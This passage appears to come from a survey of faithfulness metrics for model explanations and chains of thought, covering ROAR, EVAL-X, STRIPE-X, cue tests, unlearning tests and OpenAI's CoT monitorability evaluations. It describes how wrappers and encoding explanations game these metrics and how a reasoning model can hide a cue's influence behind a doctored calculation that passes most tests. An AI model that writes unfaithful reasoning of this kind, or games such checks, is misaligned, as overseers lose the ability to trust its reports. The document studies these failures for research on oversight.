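The wrapper works because fragments look different from complete texts. ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a metric from 2019, avoids this problem. The tester removes the supposedly important features from every training and test example, then trains a new model on what remains. If the new model does badly, the removed features were important. A rule hidden in the old model has no effect, because the tester never runs the old model on incomplete inputs.

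Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is not the one the tester wanted to explain. In the loan example, the faithful explanation is that the model uses the postcode. But if the form also asks for the applicant's nearest branch, a model retrained without postcodes can use the branch and do almost as well, so the faithful explanation gets a poor score. Retraining measures how well the label can be predicted from the remaining data, which need not match what the original model uses.

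Hsia and colleagues also discuss a 2021 proposal by Hase and others to add randomly masked copies of each example to the original training data. The tester can then examine the same model that the explanation describes, and that model has already been trained on incomplete inputs. This deals with accidental errors, but an owner can still put a wrapper around the finished model.

According to *Don't be fooled* (2023), retraining also takes a lot of computation because each type of explanation needs a new model, and the new model can learn to predict the label from the locations of the removed features. An explanation method could then score well because of where it removes features, regardless of what those features contained.

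### Explanations that encode the answer

An explanation encodes the answer if its form, or the choice of what it includes, signals the answer instead of giving the evidence for it. Hsia and colleagues imagine a program that highlights a full stop in every film review it classifies as positive and a comma in every review it classifies as negative. Neither mark is evidence about the film, but a model trained on these explanations could recover the predictions perfectly.

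*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that existing explanation methods learn to encode the answer in their choice of features. One such method, L2X, trains a selector network, which picks out important features, together with a predictor network, which sees only those features and gives the answer. On small images of handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy with a single pixel. Because the brightness of one pixel cannot show which of ten digits someone wrote, the predictor relied on the pixel's position. The selector had identified the digit from the complete image and passed on the answer by choosing one of 784 positions.

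Training encourages this. Jethani and colleagues prove that the best solution selects at most one feature when the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as labels, and training penalizes each selected feature.

Their remedy, EVAL-X, uses a separate evaluator model. During training, a coin flip decides whether to hide each feature. Because the hiding is random, the pattern of visible features carries no information about the label, so the evaluator has to learn from the features' values. The tester then shows it only the features that an explanation selected. Given the single pixels that L2X selected, the evaluator's accuracy was 11.4%, close to guessing. Jethani and colleagues also introduced an explanation method, REAL-X, which trains its predictor on randomly hidden features in the same way. Given the pixels that REAL-X selected, the evaluator reached 86.7%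 accuracy.

Hsia and colleagues then found two ways to encode predictions that EVAL-X did not detect. They tested them on film reviews with a model that was 92.5% accurate, and counted an encoding as detected if the evaluator's accuracy was more than ten points below the model's.

The first method counts how often each word occurs in positive and negative training reviews. For a new review, it obtains the model's prediction and highlights the words most typical of the predicted label. With five highlighted words, the evaluator's accuracy was 77.6%, so EVAL-X would have flagged these explanations. With ten words, accuracy was 83.7%, just within the limit, and with a hundred it was 92.4%.

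The second method tries the words of a review on the evaluator itself until one gives the same prediction as the model. A single word per review is then enough to match the model's accuracy. Someone without access to the evaluator can train substitutes on the same data. With a majority vote among four substitutes, 50-word explanations stayed within the limit.

The words found by counting are better evidence than full stops and commas. "Superb" suggests a positive review, and EVAL-X correctly scores it as predictive. But the method selected the word by looking up the model's answer, without examining how the model reached it, and the model may have relied on other words. EVAL-X in its usual form tests whether the highlighted words predict the correct label, so it cannot detect whether the model used them.

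The evaluator can instead learn to predict the model's own outputs, which Jethani and colleagues allow. The tester would then run the model only on complete texts, so a wrapper that responds to fragments would be useless. But the evaluator would learn only which words predict the output. If two words always appeared together, the evaluator could not show which one the model used, just as realistic data could not separate gender from title in the lender's form.

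### A stricter definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned the idea into a condition on probabilities. An explanation encodes if, for some of the explanations it gives,

P(label | values shown, these features selected) ≠ P(label | values shown)

A reader who already knows the values of the highlighted features learns more about the label from seeing that the explanation selected them.

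Their main example has three fair coin flips, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. If c = 1, the label copies a with probability 0.9. If c = 0, it copies b with probability 0.9. The explanation shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, but never shows c. A reader who knows only that a = 1 should give a label of 1 a probability of 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. A reader who also knows that the explanation selected a can infer that c = 1, which raises the probability to 0.9.

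Jethani and colleagues describe a medical case with the same structure. For a patient with chest pain, the blood level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts the risk of death. An explanation that highlights only the relevant image leaves out the troponin level that made it relevant.

ROAR gives the coin-flip explanation the best possible score, because the label is independent of everything left after removing the selected flip. EVAL-X does better. In the version that Puli and colleagues analyse, the score is the average log probability the evaluator gives to the true label, which for the encoding explanation is 0.9·ln 0.7 + 0.1·ln 0.3 ≈ −0.44.

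Puli and colleagues propose a modified score, STRIPE-X:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information about the label in the selection, given the values shown)

The information term is zero for an explanation that does not encode. The researchers set α to 20 in their experiments. For the coin flips, the probabilities give these scores:

| Explanation shows | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X, α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
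| The relevant flip and c | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| The relevant flip without c | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always a | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Puli and colleagues prove that, with no limit on length, the explanation with the highest EVAL-X score does not encode. But people usually want short explanations, and if an explanation may show only one flip, the encoding one scores highest.

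REAL-X has this weakness too. In tests by Jethani and colleagues with no fixed limit on the number of features it could select, it always selected the feature that played the role of c. But Puli and colleagues ran it on images in which a colour determined whether the upper or lower animal picture set the label. When they allowed it to select only one of four patches, its choices matched the encoding explanation on every image.

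The proof about EVAL-X can hold even though the encodings of Hsia and colleagues matched the model's accuracy. One reason is that the proof concerns log-probabilities rather than accuracy. In the coin-flip example, an evaluator given only a = 1 predicts the label 1. Since the explanation shows a only when c = 1, this prediction is right 90% of the time, as often as a prediction from all three flips, so the encoding explanation ties with the best one on accuracy.

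The proof also assumes a perfect evaluator. Puli and colleagues construct an evaluator that wrongly treats one meaningless feature as certain proof of label 1 and another as certain proof of label 0. An explanation that switches between these two features gets a perfect score. The word-by-word search of Hsia and colleagues can find and exploit errors of this kind.

STRIPE-X penalizes encoding much more heavily. As a side effect, always showing c, which alone reveals nothing about the label, scores better in the table than showing the flip that matters. The proof that STRIPE-X ranks encoding explanations last also lets α grow as the encoded information shrinks, so an explanation that encodes only slightly can escape a fixed penalty of 20. Puli and colleagues note that raising α makes errors in estimating the information term more harmful. Training an explainer to maximize STRIPE-X would reward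 it for exploiting either weakness.

Encoding can occur even if nobody optimizes an explanation for a metric. Puli and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3 short reviews with one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the two adjectives. The prompt told the model to predict the sentiment and select all the words it based its prediction on. For more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that described the film but left out the ending that determined which adjective that was. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the −0.69 that an explanation can get here without encoding anything.

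### What a high score means when the metric was the target

Some researchers optimize faithfulness metrics openly. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) ask why anyone who accepts a metric as a measure of quality should use LIME instead of searching directly for the explanation with the best score.

They average comprehensiveness and sufficiency over every number of removed or inserted words, from none to all, so the score depends only on the order in which an explanation ranks the words. A sentence of 19 words, the average in their data, has more than 10¹⁷ possible orders, so their program builds the ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 most promising partial rankings at each step. It beat every established method they tried and took slightly less time per sentence than LIME.

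The bank's software did this when it tried every field and reported the loan amount. Zhou and Shah tested whether their search had exploited similar quirks by planting known reasons in the data. They randomized the labels of film reviews, then inserted or replaced words so that only these changes predicted the new labels. A model has to use the planted words to do well on this data. The next table compares the target score with the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top.

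| Method | Target score | One inserted word | Inserted sentence, both classes | Inserted sentence, positive class only | Replaced words, both classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.720 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Simple gradient | 0.218 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The search did about as well as its competitors, and Zhou and Shah conclude that the worry about Goodhart's law is largely unfounded here. Optimizing the metric did not ruin the explanations, which supports their conclusion, but a large advantage on the target score did not reliably carry over. The simple gradient's target score was less than a third of the search's, yet it found slightly more of the planted words when the researchers had inserted sentences into both classes.

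The planted words are a held-out test because the search has no access to the list and cannot optimize against it. Zhou and Shah also compared the methods on four other metrics, and the search mostly did well. Those metrics are weaker evidence because they also remove words and measure how the same model responds. One of them measures how well an explanation's ranking matches the effect of removing each word separately. A method called occlusion defines a word's importance as that effect, so it scores a perfect 1.000 by construction.

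The optimization pressure in this experiment was also mild, because the search could only reorder the words in its ranking and nobody had altered the model. If the model had been inside Hsia and colleagues' wrapper, the search would have optimized the ranking against the wrapper's artificial reactions.

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, train a neural network to produce explanations that score highly on ten faithfulness metrics, all based on removing or inserting features. They collect explanations from existing methods, drop near-duplicates, and keep only those that pass a threshold on all ten metrics. The network first learns to imitate these explanations. Training then gradually shifts to a second objective, which rewards a high correlation between the importance of the removed features and the change in the model's output.

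Guo and colleagues tested DeepFaith on 12 combinations of models and datasets, covering images, text and tables, and ranked it against existing methods on the same ten metrics. It had the best average rank on ten of the combinations and tied for the best on the other two. They used separate examples for training and testing, so the network had not simply memorized explanations. But they had already used all ten metrics to select its training data.

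The result therefore shows that DeepFaith predicts well how a model responds when someone removes features. That is useful if the model treats incomplete inputs sensibly. Guo and colleagues go further and present the explanation that is optimal on these metrics as a substitute for the missing ground truth. They support this with a proof that a single explanation can be optimal on all ten metrics, but the proof doesn't correct a flaw that the metrics share. Deleting the loan amount had the largest effect on the bank's model, so an explanation that is optimal on these metrics would rank the loan amount first.

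DeepFaith's main practical advantage is speed, because once trained, it explains an input without running the model. This also means that if the owner changes the model, the explanations stay the same until someone retrains the explainer.

### Training a model to have better-looking explanations

Explanation-guided learning optimizes the model instead of the explainer. Developers mark the parts of an input that should matter and use them in training, for example by penalizing the model when its explanation differs from the marked parts. They hope the model will learn to rely on those parts. But Heo and colleagues used the same kind of penalty to produce false explanations, so an explanation that matches the marked parts doesn't by itself show that the model relies on them.

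In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this with pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds. In the training data, the type of clothing was correlated with a shortcut: a coloured square in the corner, the kind of background, or a tint over the whole image. The researchers could measure what the model relied on without using an explanation, by breaking the correlation in the test images or by showing the model only the clothing or only the shortcut.

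They compared two ways of using the marked outlines of the clothing. One penalized the model if its gradient map highlighted anything outside the outline or differed from the outline. The other used the outlines to alter the training images, which worked best when they added copies that showed only the clothing.

| Training method | Largest average gain in plausibility | Largest average gain in accuracy without the shortcut |
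|---|---|---|
| Penalizing the explanation | 14 points | 1.6 points |
| Altering the training images | more modest | 4.8 points |

Plausibility here is the share of the explanation's total importance that falls on the clothing. The penalties improved plausibility most but changed the model's behaviour only a little. The gains were clearest for explanation methods based on gradients, like the one used in training, and weaker for LIME, SHAP and occlusion. Training on the clothing alone did more to reduce reliance on the shortcut, especially for coloured squares and backgrounds, which the researchers could cut away. It helped less with the tint, because the clothing was tinted too.

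Dembinsky and colleagues measured faithfulness by perturbing the features that an explanation ranked as important and checking whether the output responded early and strongly. When the background was strongly correlated with the label, training on the clothing alone made the model more accurate and less reliant on the background, but the faithfulness score fell for all six explanation methods they tried.

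In another case, the researchers used both approaches together against the coloured square. The model relied less on the square, and its explanations highlighted much more of the clothing, but their faithfulness scores fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training had shifted the explanations towards the clothing more than it had shifted the model's decisions. Before this training, some explanations had highlighted the square and scored well on faithfulness. They looked wrong because the model was using the wrong evidence, which a developer checking for shortcuts needs to know.

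## How is a written chain of thought tested for faithfulness?

A model reads its own chain of thought before it answers, so researchers can edit the reasoning as well as the question and see whether the answer changes. They developed the main tests on models not trained to pass them.

In a hypothetical example, a model correctly answers C to a multiple-choice physics question, but switches to B when told in the prompt that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. Its CoT contains a calculation with an error that leads to B and doesn't mention the professor. The CoT is unfaithful because it leaves out what changed the answer, but it can pass most of these tests.

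### Editing the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four edits, each aimed at one way in which a CoT could be unfaithful:

- Early answering cuts the CoT short before the model answers. If the answer is already the one the model gives after the complete CoT, the missing sentences made no difference.
- Adding mistakes puts an error into one sentence, and the model continues from there. If the final answer stays the same, the model may be ignoring its reasoning.
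- Paraphrasing rewords the beginning of the CoT. If accuracy falls, the original wording may have carried information that a human reader would miss.
- Filler tokens replace the whole CoT with dots. If the dots improve accuracy too, the model may be profiting from the extra computation and not from the written steps.

The researchers applied the edits to an assistant model with 175 billion parameters. The dots did not raise accuracy, and paraphrasing barely lowered it. The effects of the other two edits varied widely by task. The table shows the approximate share of answers an edit changed, averaged over the places in the CoT where the researchers made it.

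| Task | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Text completion | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the easy science questions, the model did equally well without a CoT, so the edits hardly mattered. Larger models also depended less on their reasoning. On seven of the study's eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a CoT more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did.

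A low score shows that the model did not need the CoT, but the CoT may still be accurate. A person who knows an answer at once can often explain it correctly afterwards. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes causal faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. A CoT is causally faithful if the answer depends on it, and explanatorily faithful if it correctly describes how the model decided.

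A high score can be misleading too. In the physics example, the model may take its answer from the last line of the calculation. Changing a number in the calculation would then change the answer, and the CoT would count as faithful. But the professor's opinion influenced the model earlier, while it was writing the calculation.

### Planting a cue

The professor's opinion is a cue, a hint added to the prompt that may sway the answer. To use one as a test, researchers run the model with and without the cue and keep the cases in which the answer moves to the hinted option. They then check the CoTs for an admission:

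faithfulness rate = CoTs that admit the cue's influence / cases in which the cue changed the answer

The physics CoT fails this test. However, the test's result depends heavily on what counts as an admission. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, classified the same 10,276 CoTs from 12 models in three ways. A search for phrases that refer to the cue gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%. When three language models also voted on the CoTs without such phrases, the rate rose to 82.6%. When another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the cue was a reason for the answer, the rate was 69.7%.

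The methods disagreed most about cues that invite the model to go along with someone's opinion. The search and vote accepted 97.3% of those CoTs, and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 53.9%. The method also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the search and vote but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found rates of 94.8% and 74.8%. An earlier study, which used different prompts and a different version of the model, had reported 39%.

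A lenient classifier would pass a slightly longer version of the physics CoT in which the model mentions the professor, says it will work out the answer independently, and then makes the same mistake. A stricter judge might reject it. But because the judge sees only the text, it could still pass a convincing false account of the cue's role.

A CoT that omits the cue may also be incomplete but otherwise accurate. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran a cue test on three small models, and at least 80% of the CoTs failed in every setting. They then replaced the failing CoTs with dots. This changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one, so the models had been using some of the reasoning that failed the cue test.

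They also sampled many CoTs for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k would admit the cue. If c of n samples do, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With the professor cue and k = 16, one model's estimated chance of admitting the cue in at least one CoT was almost 0.9. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, since the model evidently can report the cue. But if each CoT had only a 13% chance of admitting the cue, independently of the others, the estimate for 16 samples would be 0.89, and an overseer who read a single CoT would usually find no admission. For cues in the form of metadata or black squares, extra samples made little difference in the small models.

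The same researchers measured how much of the cue's influence passes through the CoT. Let x be the question and c the CoT the model writes for it, and let x′ and c′ be the question with the cue and the CoT the model writes then. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

To measure the indirect effect, the tester removes the cue from the prompt but keeps the CoT the model wrote with the cue present. With the professor cue, this effect differed reliably from zero for all three small models on every task, even though the CoTs did not mention the cue. This is good evidence that the CoTs influenced the answers, but not that they were honest about the cue. The doctored physics calculation would have a large indirect effect because it steers the model to B.

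Longer reasoning can also raise the score. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), gpt-oss-120b acknowledged an explicit cue in the user's message in 15% of the relevant cases at low reasoning effort, 60% at medium and 82% at high, though it followed the cue about equally often at each level. With more text, the model has more room to report the cue, but the judge also has more chances to find a sentence that sounds like an admission.

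A related test inserts a random word into the question. If the word changes the answer, the explanation should mention it. In one example from Siegel and colleagues, adding "greyish" to the description of a building reversed a model's judgement about whether a man was outdoors, but the explanation did not mention the word. The original score is the share of influential words that explanations mention. A model can get 100% by repeating the whole question in every explanation, even though readers can't learn from this which words mattered.

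Siegel and colleagues call a metric gameable to the extent that a model can score well even when the words it mentions are statistically unrelated to the words that matter. They prove that their phi-CCT avoids this problem. It is the correlation, over many insertions, between whether the inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Copying the question does not raise the score, but the score depends on how often the inserted words change the answer. Suppose explanations mention 80% of the words that change the answer and 40% of the others. The phi-CCT is 0.41 if half of all inserted words change the answer but 0.24 if a tenth do, although the explanations are just as informative.

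Their other metric, F-AUROC, corrects for this by treating the mention of a word as a classifier's prediction that the word mattered. It combines the rates of correct and false mentions across prompts for short or detailed explanations, and uninformative explanations score 0.5. Neither metric checks what an explanation says about the word, so an explanation that names the word but misdescribes its role would pass.

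Across 75 models, larger and more capable ones did better on all these metrics, but Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their chains of thought. These results can both be true, because a larger model may describe its decisions better and still depend less on the description.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Cue tests have less to measure as models improve, because a model that ignores the cue has no influence to report. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem and uses simulatability instead, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) had already proposed testing explanations by what a reader could infer from them about the model's answers to new questions.

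Mayne and colleagues had models answer questions about, for instance, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would resign, and explain each answer. Another model, the predictor, then had to guess the first model's answer about a similar person who differed in at most two respects. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

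If an explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes a third of the errors, so the gain is 0.33. A useless explanation scores 0, and a misleading one scores below 0.

The researchers used five predictors to test 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of questions. The gain ranged from 11% to 37%. They reached the same conclusions when they used chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users. Explanations from another model that had given the same answer helped the predictors less, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about the model itself, beyond sensible remarks about the case.

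But 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a car kill four men and making it swerve into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

The benefit may also be limited to simple decisions like these. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts. Two Qwen models' original explanations did not help any of five predictors, compared with seeing the transcript alone.

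An unfaithful explanation passes a simulatability test if it happens to predict the model's decisions well. In the loan example, the bank's model decides by postcode. If applicants in the favoured postcodes nearly always have high incomes, an explanation that names income will predict most decisions about real applicants. Mayne and colleagues took their related inputs from real data, which avoids implausible cases but still makes it hard to separate features that usually occur together, such as gender and title on the lender's form.

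### Giving the reasoning to another model

Another approach is to give the CoT to a second model and check whether it reaches the same answer. This measures whether the text contains enough information to determine the answer. The doctored physics calculation passes this test because any reader who follows it arrives at B.

The second model may also succeed for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) gave models complete and shortened CoTs written by other models. Complete CoTs often led to the right result, but the shortened ones showed that the reasons varied by task. On MMLU-Pro exam questions, success depended strongly on what the second model already knew, while on logic puzzles it depended on partial answers in the text.

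### Removing knowledge from the model

If a CoT mentions that copper conducts electricity, deleting the sentence doesn't make the model forget the fact. The answer may stay the same even though the model relied on it. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore try to remove the knowledge from the model's parameters. Their test works as follows:

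1. Ask a question with and without a CoT, and continue only if both answers agree.
2. For each sentence of the CoT, train a separate copy of the model to find that sentence less probable, so that it loses the information in it.
3. Ask each copy the question again, without a CoT.

The test gives a verdict on the whole CoT and a score for each sentence:

FF-HARD = 1 if any copy gives a different answer, and 0 otherwise

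FF-SOFT = probability of the original answer before unlearning − its probability after

A clumsy edit could change the answer by damaging the model in general. To check for this, the researchers tested the edited copies on 20 other questions from the same dataset. The copies gave the same answers as the original about 95% to 99% of the time, and scores on a general exam barely changed.

Across four models and four question sets, between 22% and 71% of CoTs passed. The pass rate was higher than in the test that adds mistakes in 12 of the 16 combinations. Tutek and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds on faithfulness, because the edit may fail to remove the knowledge or the model may be able to reach the same answer another way.

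The test is lenient, though, when used to judge a complete CoT. A CoT needs only one influential sentence to pass, so it can contain one genuine step and nine invented ones. It can also pass while omitting a cue. When Zaman and Srivastava applied the test to CoTs that had failed their cue test, at least half of those from Llama-3.2-3B passed wherever the test was applicable.

The more thoroughly a copy of the model had unlearned a step, the more often its answer changed, with a correlation of 0.935. Tutek and colleagues take this as a sign that the chains of thought are generally faithful. It could also mean that stronger edits disturb the model more on that question, and their checks on other questions might not reveal this disturbance.

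Participants' ratings of how strongly a sentence supported the model's answer correlated only weakly with FF-SOFT (0.15).

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) separates three properties that a faithful CoT should have. P stands for the prompt, C for the CoT and A for the answer.

- Sufficiency means that the CoT determines the answer. Formally, the entropy H(A | C), which is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the CoT, is low.
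- Completeness means that the CoT leaves out nothing in the prompt that matters to the answer. Formally, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, so the prompt gives no further information about the answer to someone who has read the CoT.
- Necessity means that changing the CoT changes the answer.

They measure sufficiency with a separate model, by calculating its uncertainty about the answer after it reads the CoT. For completeness and necessity, they block the original model's access to the prompt or to the CoT while it produces the answer. They then compare the resulting answer probabilities p with the usual ones:

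KL-DE = D( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) )

KL-Nec = D( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and increases as they become more different. A complete CoT should have a low KL-DE, and a necessary CoT should have a high KL-Nec.

Another pair of measures uses gradients. For each token t (a word or part of a word), g(t) is the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to that token, which indicates how sensitive the answer is to a small change in it. Grad-DE is the prompt's share of the total g(t) and should be low, while Grad-Nec is the CoT's share and should be high.

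Invented figures for a question with two options show how the KL measures behave. The middle columns give the model's confidence in its answer.

| What the model does | Prompt and CoT | CoT only | Prompt only | KL-DE | KL-Nec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem in the CoT | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Follows a cue, and the CoT is irrelevant | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Follows a cue, and the CoT admits it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
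| Follows a cue, and a doctored CoT supports the hinted answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The honest CoT and the doctored CoT get the same scores. Both count as complete because each contains enough to predict the answer and the prompt adds nothing. If the model had needed the doctored calculation to reach its answer, the doctored CoT would have had the scores in the first row and passed all three tests. The measures can show that information reached the answer through the CoT, but not that the CoT accurately describes where the information came from.

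Jia and colleagues checked their measures against a cue test. They used difficult science questions on which a cue had changed the model's answer, and had four frontier models judge whether each CoT stated that the cue had influenced it. By this standard, the judges rated 89.4% of CoTs from Qwen3-8B as faithful, but only 54.3% of those from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The entropy and gradient measures also rated Qwen3-8B as more faithful. KL-Nec ranked the two models in the opposite order, because blocking access to the CoT changed Qwen3-8B's answers less.

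One possible explanation, based on the table, is that a model that openly follows a cue can still find the cue in the prompt when it can't read its CoT, so an honest admission is unlikely to be necessary for its answer. KL-DE has a different weakness. In a model trained to repair code, it varied strongly and erratically with the model's certainty about its answer, so Jia and colleagues rely mainly on the gradient measures.

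There is still little evidence for those measures. With only two models to rank, a random ranking would be right half the time. The ranking they were checked against also came from a cue test, where it is uncertain what counts as an admission.

### How researchers test the tests

A better check needs explanations that researchers already know to be faithful or unfaithful. The edited models of Zaman and Srivastava, which gave Berlin or London as the capital of France, were an attempt to provide them. Each metric gets a score:

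diagnosticity = share of pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher than the unfaithful one

The researchers used two language models and four kinds of task: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering multi-step questions. The table gives the lowest and highest result for each CoT metric. Random scores would give 0.5. CC-SHAP, a metric by Parcalabescu and Frank, uses SHAP to check whether the same parts of the prompt matter to the answer and to the explanation.

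| Metric | Lowest diagnosticity | Highest diagnosticity |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Filler tokens | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.32 | 0.94 |

Paraphrasing was the most consistent metric, but it beat 0.5 by a statistically significant margin in only five of the eight combinations. No metric did so on the multi-step questions. The filler-token test scored 0.82 on fact-checking with one model and 0.28 with the other, so a good result on one model is weak evidence that a test will work on another.

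A simulatability test and the test that inserts words had diagnosticity scores close to zero. Scores can fall this far below chance because the formula counts ties as failures, and a yes-or-no metric gives many pairs of explanations the same score. With the Qwen model on fact-checking, diagnosticity for the filler-token test rose from 0.01 to 0.82 when the researchers measured the change in the model's confidence instead of whether its answer changed.

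The edits were not always reliable either. In less than half of the analogy cases, the edited models assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other explanation. Some of the failures may therefore be due to the edited models rather than the metrics. The researchers also wrote most of the explanations to fit the edits, which made the comparison cleaner but less like judging a model's own CoT.

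Faithfulness tests can also use human labels as the standard. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines a benchmark in which annotators had marked 340 chains of thought as unfaithful. About 69% of these led to wrong answers. Annotators may notice a bad argument more easily than a good argument that the model did not use, so their labels could partly measure errors rather than unfaithfulness. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) shares Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to having people judge faithfulness at all.

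### Faithfulness and monitorability

An overseer often needs to know something narrower than whether a CoT is faithful, such as whether the model is cheating on a task. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that complete faithfulness is too strict a requirement and may be impossible to measure, which is why OpenAI concentrates on monitorability. For example, a model that does a long multiplication may use the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down. Its CoT is then not fully faithful, but a monitor that knows the same fact can still follow it.

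Conversely, a monitor can fail to understand accurate reasoning. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a study in which DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code. They identified a direction in the model's activations associated with spotting a vulnerability. Suppressing it changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is some evidence that the model used something corresponding to the stated reasoning step, although the difference was only borderline significant.

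A jury of three language models then labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect, given the code, the CoT, the model's answer and the reference answer. Its accuracy was 0.42, while labelling every analysis correct would have scored 0.53. Across three models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Two people with the same information agreed with each other moderately well, so the labels were not arbitrary. Since the jury failed even with all the information it needed, a monitor's failure doesn't show that a CoT is unfaithful.

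Li and colleagues' other study is the hint experiment in which the final answer alone was enough to match the monitor on all 22 cases. The hint was an expert's supposed opinion. They made seven attempts to find a compact place inside the model that controlled the hint's effect, and all seven failed. The expert was mentioned in 73% of the chains of thought examined. Li and colleagues don't count this as proof of faithfulness, because a chain of thought can mention the expert without describing how the opinion affected the answer.

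One proposal is that anyone who makes a claim about chain-of-thought (CoT) oversight attach a licensing statement, which sets out how the evidence may be used. The statement lists the links from the model to the CoT, from the CoT to the output, and from both to the monitor's verdict, and marks each as supported, unsupported or assumed. For the study of expert opinion, it permits using the monitor to flag answers swayed by such an opinion in similar cases, but not presenting the CoT as an account of how the model reached its answer.

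### OpenAI's monitorability evaluations

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They fall into three groups:

- Intervention evaluations change something, such as adding a cue, and test whether a monitor can tell from the CoT why the model's behaviour changed.
- Process evaluations use tasks with few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list the possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
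- Outcome-property evaluations use outputs with a property that researchers can measure reliably, such as whether a program exploits a flaw in its tests. The monitor has to predict that property.

The main score, g-mean², multiplies two rates, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains:

g-mean² = share of positive cases the monitor flags × share of negative cases it leaves alone

Intervention evaluations compare a model's answers with and without a cue, and they need to account for the fact that the model may sometimes choose the hinted answer for other reasons. If it chooses that answer in 20% of runs without the cue and 80% with it, the cue's total effect is 60 percentage points, so the cue accounts for 60/80, or 75%, of the hinted answers in the runs that include it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives a score that divides the share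 of these answers that the monitor attributes to the cue by the share the cue caused, up to a maximum of 1. A monitor that attributes 60% of them to the cue would score 0.6/0.75 = 0.8.

OpenAI found that monitoring a model's chain of thought was much more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs in almost every setting. Longer reasoning made models easier to monitor. In two large reinforcement-learning runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little, though two runs are too few to rule out a decline with more training. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation this takes a "monitorability tax".

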